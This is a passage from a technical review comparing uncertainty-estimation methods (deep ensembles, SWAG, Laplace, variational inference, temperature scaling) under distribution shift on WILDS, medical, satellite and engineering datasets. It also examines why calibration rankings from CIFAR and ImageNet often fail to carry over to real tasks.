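| SWAG | 0.302 | 0.117 | 30.8% | 0.501 | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.270 | 0.053 | 21.2% | 0.590 | 1.0% | 0.099 |
| Last-layer Bayes by Backprop | 0.282 | 0.097 | 30.6% | 0.448 | 3.8% | 0.045 |
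| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.312 | 0.019 | 34.2% | 0.271 | 12.2% | 0.071 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.337 | 0.033 | 33.8% | 0.270 | 12.6% | 0.085 |

The deep ensemble was more accurate and much better calibrated than the MAP network on all three datasets. Running SWAG within each ensemble member slightly improved accuracy on two of the datasets but did not consistently improve calibration. Accuracy on RxRx1 was low partly because the networks received only three of the six available image channels.

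In the worst FMoW region, the ensemble was better calibrated than the MAP network but still far too confident. The MAP network's average confidence was 84% and it was right 31% of the time, while the ensemble's average confidence was 61% and it was right 34% of the time.

All members of these ensembles started from the same ImageNet weights, and only their last layers were randomly initialized separately. Tran and colleagues had found that such ensembles are weaker than those whose members were pretrained separately, but the WILDS results show that they can still be far better than a single network.

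### Laplace and variational inference on the same images

On the camera-trap images, last-layer Laplace had the lowest calibration error of any single-network method, with little loss in F1. On FMoW, its accuracy in the worst region fell by ten points and its calibration was worse than the MAP network's. On RxRx1, its calibration error was lower than the MAP network's, but it classified only 1% of the images correctly.

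Seligmann and colleagues attribute these failures to the approximation itself, because drawing more samples raised accuracy only slightly. This was true on FMoW, where accuracy in the worst region did not change with 100 samples and rose only to 24.3% with 1,000. On RxRx1, however, going from 10 to 100 samples raised accuracy from 1.0% to 6.1% and lowered the calibration error to 0.037, so much of the failure on cell images was sampling noise. Seligmann and colleagues also sampled the weights instead of using the closed-form prediction that Daxberger and colleagues recommend, and the closed form might give better results. Daxberger and colleagues had reported better results for Laplace on WILDS data. Seligmann and colleagues think this is most likely because the Daxberger team started from networks already trained on those datasets.

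Variational inference also did badly on the cell images. Bayes by Backprop reached less than half the MAP network's accuracy, and neither narrower priors nor a colder posterior made it competitive. An early version of IVON had 0.3% accuracy. Its ECE of 0.009 was still the lowest of any method with its standard settings, because it assigned low confidence to all its predictions.

The MAP network had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 7.20 on these images, which is worse than the $\log 1139 = 7.04$ from giving each of the 1,139 treatments the same probability. Its accuracy was about 95 times that of guessing, but its NLL was still worse because its errors were so confident. The deep ensemble did better, with an NLL of 5.68.

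### Wealth estimates

PovertyMap is the only one of the six tasks with a numerical target, and the only one whose networks were trained from scratch. Predictions from all methods except the early IVON had similar correlations with true wealth. The deep ensemble reached 0.52 and the MAP network 0.49, but results varied so much with the choice of held-out countries that this difference is weak evidence that the ensemble is better.

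The methods differed more in calibration, measured as the average gap between the intended and actual coverage of their intervals. The intervals were always too narrow, and the gap was 0.38 for the MAP network, Laplace and SWAG, 0.32 for dropout, 0.28 for the deep ensemble and 0.21 for rank-1 variational inference.

Much of this is because the researchers fixed the noise in every prediction at a standard deviation of 0.1, the value the MAP network learned when the noise was not fixed. On the shifted images, the MAP network's typical error was about 0.52, five times the fixed noise level. Only disagreement among networks could widen the intervals, so methods with more varied networks had an advantage. A more realistic noise level would probably have reduced the differences between methods.

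Building an ensemble from the best single-network method may not produce the best ensemble. On PovertyMap, Bayes by Backprop was among the better-calibrated single-network methods, but its ensemble was the worst calibrated of the ensembles tested.

### Text classification with pretrained transformers

For the two text datasets, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Here the ranking of the methods changed completely.

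| Method | CivilComments accuracy, worst group | CivilComments ECE, worst group | CivilComments ECE, all comments | Amazon accuracy, 10th percentile | Amazon ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 42.0% | 0.353 | 0.012 | 45.3% | 0.067 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | 0.349 | 0.010 | 45.3% | 0.058 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6% | 0.417 | 0.007 | 44.7% | 0.020 |
| SWAG | 44.8% | 0.197 | 0.152 | 43.6% | 0.032 |
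| Last-layer Laplace | 42.4% | 0.348 | 0.011 | 45.5% | 0.067 |
| Last-layer Bayes by Backprop | 53.7% | 0.362 | 0.056 | 52.7% | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop | 52.5% | 0.338 | 0.041 | 53.3% | 0.105 |

On the text tasks, the deep ensemble was almost indistinguishable from a single network. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that its members all end in the same mode because they start close together in weight space. This can't be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also shared their starting weights and still improved a lot over single networks. Fine-tuning was nearly as long for text, with 84,000 weight updates on CivilComments compared with 97,000 on the image task iWildCam. The text models had lower learning rates, which may have kept them closer to their starting point, but the study did not test this. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure might be specific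 to that architecture.

Last-layer Bayes by Backprop, the simplest variational method in the study, raised accuracy by 12 percentage points in the worst CivilComments group and by 7 points on the main Amazon score. The researchers tested two possible reasons, but the cause is still unknown. Reducing the MAP network's weight decay made it more accurate on CivilComments, but not as accurate as Bayes by Backprop. On Amazon, restricting dropout and SWAG to the last layer did not make them match Bayes by Backprop either.

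Across all the CivilComments test data, accuracy was 91.8% with Bayes by Backprop and 91.6% with the MAP network, so the improvement was concentrated in particular groups. On Amazon, average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 69.5%, but the NLL worsened from 0.815 to 0.898 because the predictions were overconfident. Ensembling five Bayes by Backprop models lowered the NLL to 0.748, the best of any method.

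SWAG's low calibration error in the worst CivilComments group is also less useful than it looks, because SWAG lowered confidence everywhere. This helped in that group, where the MAP network was very overconfident, but made SWAG clearly underconfident on the test data as a whole.

### Calibration across eight image tasks

Roschewitz and colleagues instead studied how to initialise a network, which loss to train it with, and how to recalibrate it afterwards. They excluded Bayesian training methods, so their results can't be used to rank SWAG, Laplace or variational inference, but they did test ensembling on more kinds of hospital data.

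In four of the eight tasks, the networks classified medical images: chest X-rays from a second hospital system, mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides from hospitals with different staining, and retinal photographs from France and India. The other four tasks use iWildCam, two sets of ImageNet classes whose test images show different subtypes from the training images, and a collection that tests networks trained on photographs with sketches, paintings and clip art. Seligmann and colleagues had left the tissue slides, called Camelyon17, out of their main comparison because batch normalisation caused most of the drop in accuracy.

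The researchers trained 420 networks. For each task, they trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four large pretrained models, or five for the medical tasks, using each of five training losses. They then recalibrated the predictions in ten ways.

Fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under distribution shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method the researchers used. A further test indicated that the improvement came from pretraining, not from the larger size of the pretrained models.

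Methods designed for shift were less impressive. One of these, energy-based calibration, had led earlier comparisons on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, it gives each image its own temperature and uses a set of images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures. Ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well when Roschewitz and colleagues gave it the same texture images. Another method, which adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features lie from familiar ones, helped on mammograms, made some results on tissue slides worse, and had little effect on several other tasks.

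The texture images help by lowering confidence. The user adds them to the calibration set, labels every class as equally likely for them, and then fits the temperature as usual. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.95 on every image and is right 95% of the time in-domain. If the user adds texture images equal to 10% of the calibration set, and the network is just as confident about them, the best-fitting confidence is $(0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5)/1.1 = 0.91$. The network is now underconfident in-domain by 0.04. But if accuracy falls to 85% at a new hospital, the network is overconfident there by 0.06 instead of 0.10. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets.

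Training with two penalties on confident predictions worked in a similar way. One penalty, label smoothing, replaces a label's probability of 1 with a slightly lower value. The other, entropy regularisation, rewards more spread-out predictions. Without recalibration, networks trained with both had the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, no training loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy.

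### Recalibrating an ensemble

To test ensembling, Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of random groups of three networks they had already trained. These groups could mix architectures, unlike the deep ensembles described so far. Averaging lowered both calibration error and Brier score under shift with every recalibration method. Ensembles of fine-tuned networks were the best calibrated overall.

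Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging their predictions gave better calibration under shift, while applying it after averaging usually gave better calibration in-domain. Scaling after averaging probably did worse under shift because averaging lowers confidence, which would have helped on shifted images, and a temperature then fitted on in-domain images cancels that drop.

The same reasoning may explain why texture images often made ensembles worse, although they helped single networks. Texture images and averaging both lower confidence, and together they can lower it too far. A recalibration method that works for a single network therefore needs separate testing before use in an ensemble.

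### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested a common way of using large pretrained models for satellite images, which is to keep the pretrained network, or encoder, fixed and train only a linear classifier on its features. They used four classification datasets to compare eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven pretrained on ordinary photographs and one with random filters. They then added artificial cloud at five levels of severity, covering from about 20% of the image to all of it.

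Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth, but confidence fell much less. At the third level, the average calibration error was 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for those pretrained on photographs, although the two groups had been equally accurate and about equally well calibrated on clear images. Pretraining on images from the same field thus did not reduce overconfidence, and the satellite encoders were also more overconfident under blur and sensor noise.

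Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on 400 clear images per dataset. At the third cloud level, it raised the satellite encoders' calibration error from 0.400 to 0.403 and the other encoders' from 0.241 to 0.251. Ovadia and colleagues had found that temperature scaling helped less under heavy corruption, and in this test it did not help at all.

Ensembles helped a little. At the third level, they lowered the calibration error of 11 of the 15 encoders tested, by an average of 0.039 for the satellite encoders and 0.007 for the others. At full cloud cover, the encoders pretrained on photographs had slightly worse average calibration error with an ensemble than with a single classifier.

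This is a weak test of ensembling, because each ensemble was five linear classifiers on one fixed encoder. If cloud makes the encoder produce misleading features, all five classifiers receive them. The ensemble's classifiers also used a different training algorithm from the single classifier, which may account for part of the difference. The FMoW ensembles, in which every layer could change, roughly halved the calibration error in the worst region.

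Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Texture images produced the same trade-off in the hospital study.

Referring doubtful images to a person did not solve the problem either. On clear images, leaving out the 10% with the least confident predictions raised accuracy on the rest, but this gain shrank to nothing as the simulated cloud thickened. When cloud covers the whole image, perhaps nobody could identify what lies beneath, so the errors may be unavoidable, but the high confidence is still unjustified.

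### Engineering measurements beyond the training range

The most severe shifts come from a study of tabular data, not images. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven datasets, including ones on concrete strength, power plant output and the remaining life of jet engines. Each method had to give intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time.

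For each dataset, the researchers made an in-domain test and two shifted ones. Under soft shift, the test data favoured one end of a physical variable but overlapped the training data. Under hard shift, the models had to predict beyond the training range on five datasets, such as the strength of concrete older than any in the training set. On the other two, they faced a new type of engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter. The table gives the share of true values inside the intervals for five of the methods. The last column gives the intervals' average width under hard shift as a share of the target's range.

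| Method | In-domain | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

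An in-domain test would have suggested that all five were close to the target. Under hard shift, none of the 11 methods that always give an interval averaged above 0.75. The researchers found no consistent difference between those methods on a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses, but seven datasets are too few to rule one out.

Dropout's intervals were narrower than the deep ensemble's but covered more of the true values, and its typical error was 23% of the target's range, compared with 36% for the ensemble. Beyond the training data, networks of this kind extend their last trend in a straight line, and the members of an ensemble do not necessarily extend it in different directions. The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger (median correlation 0.65), but they did not widen enough. The study included no single network of the same kind as the ensemble's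 members, so it does not show how much ensembling itself contributed.

Recalibrating on the training source could not fix some methods' failures. In the building dataset, the training designs had glazing on up to 25% of their area and the test designs on 40%. Tree-based models predicted the same heating load at 40% as at 25%, and their intervals contained at most 4% of the true values. Gaussian processes produced wider intervals farther from the training data, but these were sometimes too wide. With one common setting, their intervals covered every test value in a ship-engine dataset but were twice as wide as the target's whole range.

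One version of conformal prediction withheld predictions for 85% of the cases under hard shift. On the air-quality data, it made predictions for about a third of the cases and covered the true value in 95% of those. On the concrete data, it made predictions for only 3% of the cases and covered the true value in 67% of those.

Better tuning did not prevent the collapse. Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on data from the training source. Improvements on that data correlated with improvements on the in-domain (0.33) and soft-shift (0.40) tests, but barely with improvements under hard shift (0.04).

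### Findings that recur and findings that change

The three claims drawn from CIFAR and ImageNet are more about proper scores than calibration error. The next table gives the NLL (lower is better) on the shifted WILDS test data, averaged over all regions for FMoW and all comments for CivilComments.

| Dataset | MAP network | Monte Carlo dropout | Last-layer Laplace | SWAG | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
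| iWildCam | 1.51 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| FMoW | 3.50 | 3.49 | 5.95 | 3.15 | 2.14 |
| RxRx1 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 15.89 | 7.55 | 5.68 |
| PovertyMap | 11.9 | 6.9 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 6.1 |
| CivilComments | 0.207 | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.396 | 0.204 |
| Amazon | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.840 | 0.800 |

Ensembling helps on all six datasets, though the gain on text is too small to justify the extra training. It also helped in the retinal tests and in Roschewitz and colleagues' tests on hospital images. The exceptions so far are ensembles whose members can differ only slightly, such as linear classifiers on one fixed encoder.

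There is less evidence on whether the ensemble's lead grows with shift, because testing this requires reliable in-domain results for the same ensembles. On RxRx1, the ensemble's lead in NLL grew from 1.46 in-domain to 1.52 on new laboratory batches, but its lead in accuracy shrank from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points. On PovertyMap, its lead in NLL grew from 4.0 to 5.8, but its lead in calibration shrank. As on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's gain on these two datasets was larger under shift in absolute terms, but not as a share of the MAP network's score.

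The claim that single-network approximations perform better than a MAP network but worse than an ensemble fails most often. SWAG fits this pattern on iWildCam and FMoW but does worse than the MAP network on the other four datasets. Dropout does better than the ensemble on Amazon and worse than the MAP network on RxRx1. Last-layer Laplace, in the form tested here, never improves on the MAP network's NLL, even on iWildCam, where it greatly improves calibration. None of these methods is therefore a safe default for someone who can do only one training run.

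## Why rankings on standard image sets may not carry over

Results from CIFAR and ImageNet could carry over to a real task in three ways: a method that beat an ordinary network could still beat it, the methods could rank in the same order, or a method could be just as well calibrated as before. The table distinguishes the first from the third, using expected calibration errors (ECE) that Seligmann and colleagues report.

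| Test images | MAP network | Deep ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10, heaviest corruption | 0.217 | 0.075 |
| iWildCam, new camera sites | 0.140 | 0.019 |
| FMoW, later years, all regions | 0.353 | 0.128 |

The ensemble helped every time, but its error still varied by a factor of almost 13. Temperature scaling shows the same pattern in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), where it gave a CIFAR-10 network an ECE of 0.003 on clean images and 0.107 on corrupted ones. Without scaling, the errors were 0.015 and 0.148. Scaling therefore helped in both cases, but the clean result was useless for predicting the error under corruption.

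### The same methods on CIFAR-10-C, iWildCam and FMoW

Seligmann and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the order of methods carries over, but their tables give the ECE of 15 methods on corrupted CIFAR-10, iWildCam and FMoW. The methods include Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains several networks together and pushes their weights apart, and the spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), which replaces a network's last layer with a Gaussian process. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the lowest ECE.

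| Method | CIFAR-10, heaviest corruption | iWildCam | FMoW, all regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.018 (1) | 0.117 (11) | 0.327 (9) |
| Ensemble of early IVON | 0.025 (2) | 0.019 (3.5) | 0.112 (3) |
| Rank-1 variational | 0.028 (3) | 0.078 (8) | 0.328 (10) |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.069 (4) | 0.014 (1) | 0.122 (4) |
| Laplace ensemble | 0.073 (5) | 0.046 (6) | 0.059 (1) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.075 (6) | 0.019 (3.5) | 0.128 (6) |
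| MultiSWAG | 0.082 (7) | 0.033 (5) | 0.124 (5) |
| SNGP | 0.084 (8) | 0.160 (15) | 0.179 (7) |
| Early IVON | 0.086 (9) | 0.088 (9) | 0.348 (11) |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop | 0.114 (10) | 0.015 (2) | 0.102 (2) |
| SVGD | 0.117 (11) | 0.146 (14) | 0.354 (14) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.141 (12) | 0.138 (12) | 0.349 (12) |
| Laplace | 0.203 (13) | 0.053 (7) | 0.449 (15) |
| MAP network | 0.217 (14) | 0.140 (13) | 0.353 (13) |
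| Bayes by Backprop | 0.268 (15) | 0.097 (10) | 0.293 (8) |

The CIFAR-10 ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with the iWildCam ranking and 0.52 with the FMoW ranking. With 15 methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.52 to be unlikely by chance. Most of the agreement comes from ensembles, which took the first six places on both real datasets. Among the other nine methods, the correlation with CIFAR-10 is −0.03 for iWildCam and 0.37 for FMoW. The correlation between iWildCam and FMoW for these nine is −0.20, mainly because Laplace and SNGP swapped places.

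The result depends on how heavily the CIFAR-10 images are corrupted and on which score is used. The next table shows the same calculation for all 15 methods at other levels of corruption and with the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

| CIFAR-10 images | ECE, iWildCam | ECE, FMoW | NLL, iWildCam | NLL, FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Corruption level 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
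| Corruption level 3 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Corruption level 5 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Results on clean and lightly corrupted images predicted almost nothing about calibration on the real datasets. One reason is that expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of the error. On clean CIFAR-10, 12 of the 15 methods were underconfident overall, so methods that lower confidence a lot did badly, and MultiSWAG came last. Lowering confidence helped on iWildCam, where 13 methods were overconfident, and on FMoW, where 14 were. Ranking the methods by signed error raises the correlation between clean CIFAR-10 and FMoW from −0.07 to 0.45, but the correlation with iWildCam only from 0.11 to 0.20.

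Rankings by NLL carried over much better. Even among the nine methods that are not ensembles, the correlation between heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 and the real data is 0.90 for iWildCam and 0.75 for FMoW. For the cell images of RxRx1, however, it is −0.20.

All of these correlations reflect differences in training as well as in the data. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a small ResNet-20 from scratch, applied variational inference to the whole network and averaged 50 samples. On the real datasets, they fine-tuned larger networks, applied variational inference only to the last layer and averaged ten samples. They used a diagonal Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 and a Kronecker-factored one on the real datasets. The method in each row of the table therefore varies somewhat between columns, which probably lowers the correlations.

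### When accuracy carries over

The best evidence that standard benchmarks are informative concerns accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one dataset and compared their accuracy on in-domain and shifted images. They plotted more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, with both axes scaled by the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$. The points usually fell close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted performance that the line explains.

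| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW | Later years | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New camera sites | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New camera sites | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Changing the architecture, regularisation, length of training or number of training images moved models along the same line relating in-domain accuracy to accuracy under shift. On shifts like FMoW's, the most accurate model in-domain is usually also the most accurate under shift, though all the models lose accuracy.

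Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such a line. Two classes form two round Gaussian clouds, and the shift multiplies the distance between their centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$. It also moves the centres in a random direction, which hardly matters when the data have many dimensions. For any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-domain accuracy})$$

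If the spread doubles and the distance stays the same, an accuracy of 0.95 becomes $\Phi(1.645/2) = 0.79$ and an accuracy of 0.99 becomes 0.88. Every classifier becomes less accurate, but their ranking cannot change.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical use. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%. Among those above 70%, higher ImageNet accuracy brought little or no improvement on four of the six datasets.

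| Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (APTOS) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The low correlations are partly due to the narrow range of accuracy among networks above 70%. On EuroSAT, most networks were already above 99% accuracy and had little room to improve. A lack of room does not explain the result on APTOS, where stronger data augmentation still improved accuracy. A small number of classes or training images cannot be the whole explanation either, because Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation with ImageNet when they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10.

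The two studies are compatible because they measure different kinds of transfer. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues kept the task and its classes fixed and changed only the test images, whereas Fang and colleagues changed the task and retrained each network on it. A hospital that trains several classifiers on its own scans and wants to know which will do best next year is closer to the situation Miller and colleagues studied. If it instead picks an uncertainty method because the method did well on ImageNet, it has less reason for confidence, because its situation is closer to the one Fang and colleagues studied.

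The cassava competition also shows that a method can still help on a new task even if benchmark rankings do not carry over. The winner's three networks had very different ImageNet accuracy but scored almost the same on cassava (89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8%), while ensembling them raised the score to 91.3%.

### Why calibration is more fragile than accuracy

Unlike accuracy, calibration depends on the scale of the logits, which training can change without changing any predicted class. In the Gaussian model above, this can reverse a calibration ranking. Suppose networks A and B always predict the same classes, but B's logits are half the size of A's, and the spread of the clouds then doubles.

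| Network | In-domain accuracy | In-domain confidence | In-domain ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted confidence | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

Network A is perfectly calibrated in-domain but worse calibrated than B after the shift. A's logits would have to be four times smaller to match the new data, and one cannot tell this from the in-domain images. The two networks are equally accurate before and after the shift.

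Real networks behave similarly in *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of ways to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels. One method measures how often models agree on the class. The theory behind it requires calibrated models, but calibration error rose sharply on RxRx1 and on ImageNet-R, the set of drawings and sculptures. Ranking models by agreement still closely matched ranking them by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.979 on RxRx1 and 0.926 on ImageNet-R. The match was better on RxRx1 even though calibration was much worse there.

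The way ECE is measured can also affect rankings. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the ECE of a family of ResNets after temperature scaling varied almost linearly with their error rate, but whether the more accurate networks had higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins. Chance differences between confidence and accuracy inflate ECE more when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 100%. Moving from an easy benchmark to a hard task therefore changes this bias, which can change the ranking even if the networks' true calibration stays the same.

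### Artificial corruptions and natural shifts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether robustness to artificial corruption predicts robustness to unmodified photographs from a new source. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Because more accurate models do better on nearly every test set, they first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. If $\beta(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend among standard models predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $a$, then

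$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{shifted accuracy} - \beta(a)$$

A model with 75% accuracy on shifted images, where the trend predicts 70%, has an effective robustness of five points.

Several training methods gave substantial effective robustness to artificial corruptions, but this was a weak predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models with a robustness intervention or extra training data, the correlation between the two kinds of robustness was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Some single corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but none was consistently reliable. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best such model reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

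Gaussian noise can make an artificial shift unrepresentative because it adds the same amount of variation in every direction, including directions in which natural images hardly vary. When Miller and colleagues replaced it with noise that has the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, noise in directions of little variation also made Hamiltonian Monte Carlo perform worse. A benchmark with a lot of such noise can therefore penalise some Bayesian methods for a weakness that matters less on natural images.

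These experiments isolate the cause only for accuracy. There is less evidence about uncertainty estimates, since Taori and colleagues did not measure calibration. The closest case is energy-based calibration, which outperformed other methods on artificial corruptions but not when Roschewitz and colleagues tested it on real shifts.

### Rare classes and changed class frequencies

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so overall accuracy equals the average accuracy across classes. On imbalanced data, the two measures can favour different methods. On iWildCam, rank-1 variational inference reached 75.0% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for the MAP network, and was almost level with the deep ensemble. Its macro F1, which weights all species equally, was 0.265 against the MAP network's 0.280, a difference within the margin of error, so the accuracy gain apparently came mostly from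 common species. The choice of metric also mattered for melanoma, where only 8.8% of the images are positive. Fang and colleagues found a clearer trend with ImageNet performance when they scored the networks by accuracy than by AUC.

Like accuracy, ECE gives little weight to species with few photographs. Imbalance plausibly changes how uncertainty methods rank, but none of these studies varied the imbalance while keeping the images and networks fixed.

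A change in class frequencies between training and use has a more predictable effect. If the images within each class look the same as before, and the share of positive cases changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the correct odds change by a known factor:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the retinal test, about 20% of the US training images were positive, compared with 41% of the Indian test images. The odds of disease were therefore 0.695/0.25 = 2.8 times as high in the Indian set, so an image with a 0.50 probability of disease in the United States would have a 0.74 probability in India. The order of the images by probability of disease stays the same, and so does the AUC. But different images are now nearest to 0.5, so a clinic that uses the US probabilities to refer the least certain cases will refer the wrong ones.

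A change in class frequencies certainly affects how well calibrated the methods are, but it is unclear whether it changes their ranking. Band and colleagues used a resampling test to rule it out as the main cause of the failed referrals in India. Class frequencies change in four of Roschewitz and colleagues' eight tasks, but always along with something else, such as the scanner, the location or the type of image.

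### Ambiguous and wrong labels

Camera-trap labels can be systematically wrong. A passing animal triggers a burst of photographs that all get the same label, but Fang and colleagues point out that the animal is not visible in some of them. CIFAR and ImageNet have cleaner labels because their makers discarded doubtful images. This filtering is also one explanation of the cold posterior effect.

Wrong test labels alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose two networks classify every image correctly, one with a confidence of 0.99 and the other with 0.92. With clean labels, their calibration errors are 0.01 and 0.08. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, both networks appear to be 90% accurate, and their measured calibration errors become 0.09 and 0.02.

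Wrong training labels can reverse the usual positive correlation between in-domain and shifted accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that this can happen when noisy data are combined with nuisance features, which are inputs unrelated to the true class. To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on inputs other than the real signal, which may do little harm until a shift changes those inputs. They prove for linear classifiers that the error under shift can then be large. It remains conjecture that label noise also changes the ranking of Bayesian methods.

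### Fine-tuning in place of training from scratch

Most benchmark results come from networks trained from random starting weights, while most users start from a pretrained network. Results for SVGD suggest that this difference can determine whether a method works. When Seligmann and colleagues trained from scratch, SVGD was clearly better calibrated than the MAP network, with a calibration error of 0.117 against 0.217 on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.255 against 0.382 on PovertyMap. When they fine-tuned pretrained networks, SVGD was no better than MAP on any of the three image datasets. SVGD pushes its networks apart, which they suspect moves them away from good pretrained weights. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test.

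Pretraining can also move accuracy off the usual line. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks followed the same line as networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, but a different one on iWildCam, where the weight decay used in fine-tuning also made a difference. They suggest, but did not test, that networks pretrained on ImageNet learn to handle varied camera angles, which helps with iWildCam's new camera traps but not with FMoW's satellite images, which are taken from directly above.

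*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested the size of the pretraining set separately from the length of pretraining. With the number of training steps fixed, a larger pretraining set had no significant effect on calibration. Longer pretraining on the same number of images made networks more accurate but worse calibrated. Showing that fine-tuning changes the ranking of Bayesian methods would require training the full set both from scratch and by fine-tuning on the same data, and no study here did that.

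### Batch normalisation on Camelyon17

Among real datasets, Camelyon17 is the clearest exception to the straight-line relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. The task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained after they averaged ten training runs per model, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

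Seligmann and colleagues trace much of the problem to batch normalisation, because slides stained differently at another hospital do not match the mean and variance recorded during training. Using the mean and variance of each test batch instead closed the gap between the old and new hospitals, removed the large variation between runs, and improved calibration. The researchers changed nothing else, so this is the best isolated of the causes, though they showed it on only one dataset.

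A drawback of using batch statistics is that a prediction for one patient then depends on which other patients are in the batch. Seligmann and colleagues used batch statistics in all of their WILDS tests, so a user who keeps the recorded values, as most software does by default, may see larger drops in performance under shift and perhaps a different ranking of methods.

### Tuning on the benchmark itself

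Researchers choose a method's settings, and often its design, by its results on CIFAR or ImageNet. Settings have a well-established effect on rankings. In the retinal test, when the images used to choose settings included some from India, the methods' ranking on the Indian test set had no correlation with the earlier ranking.

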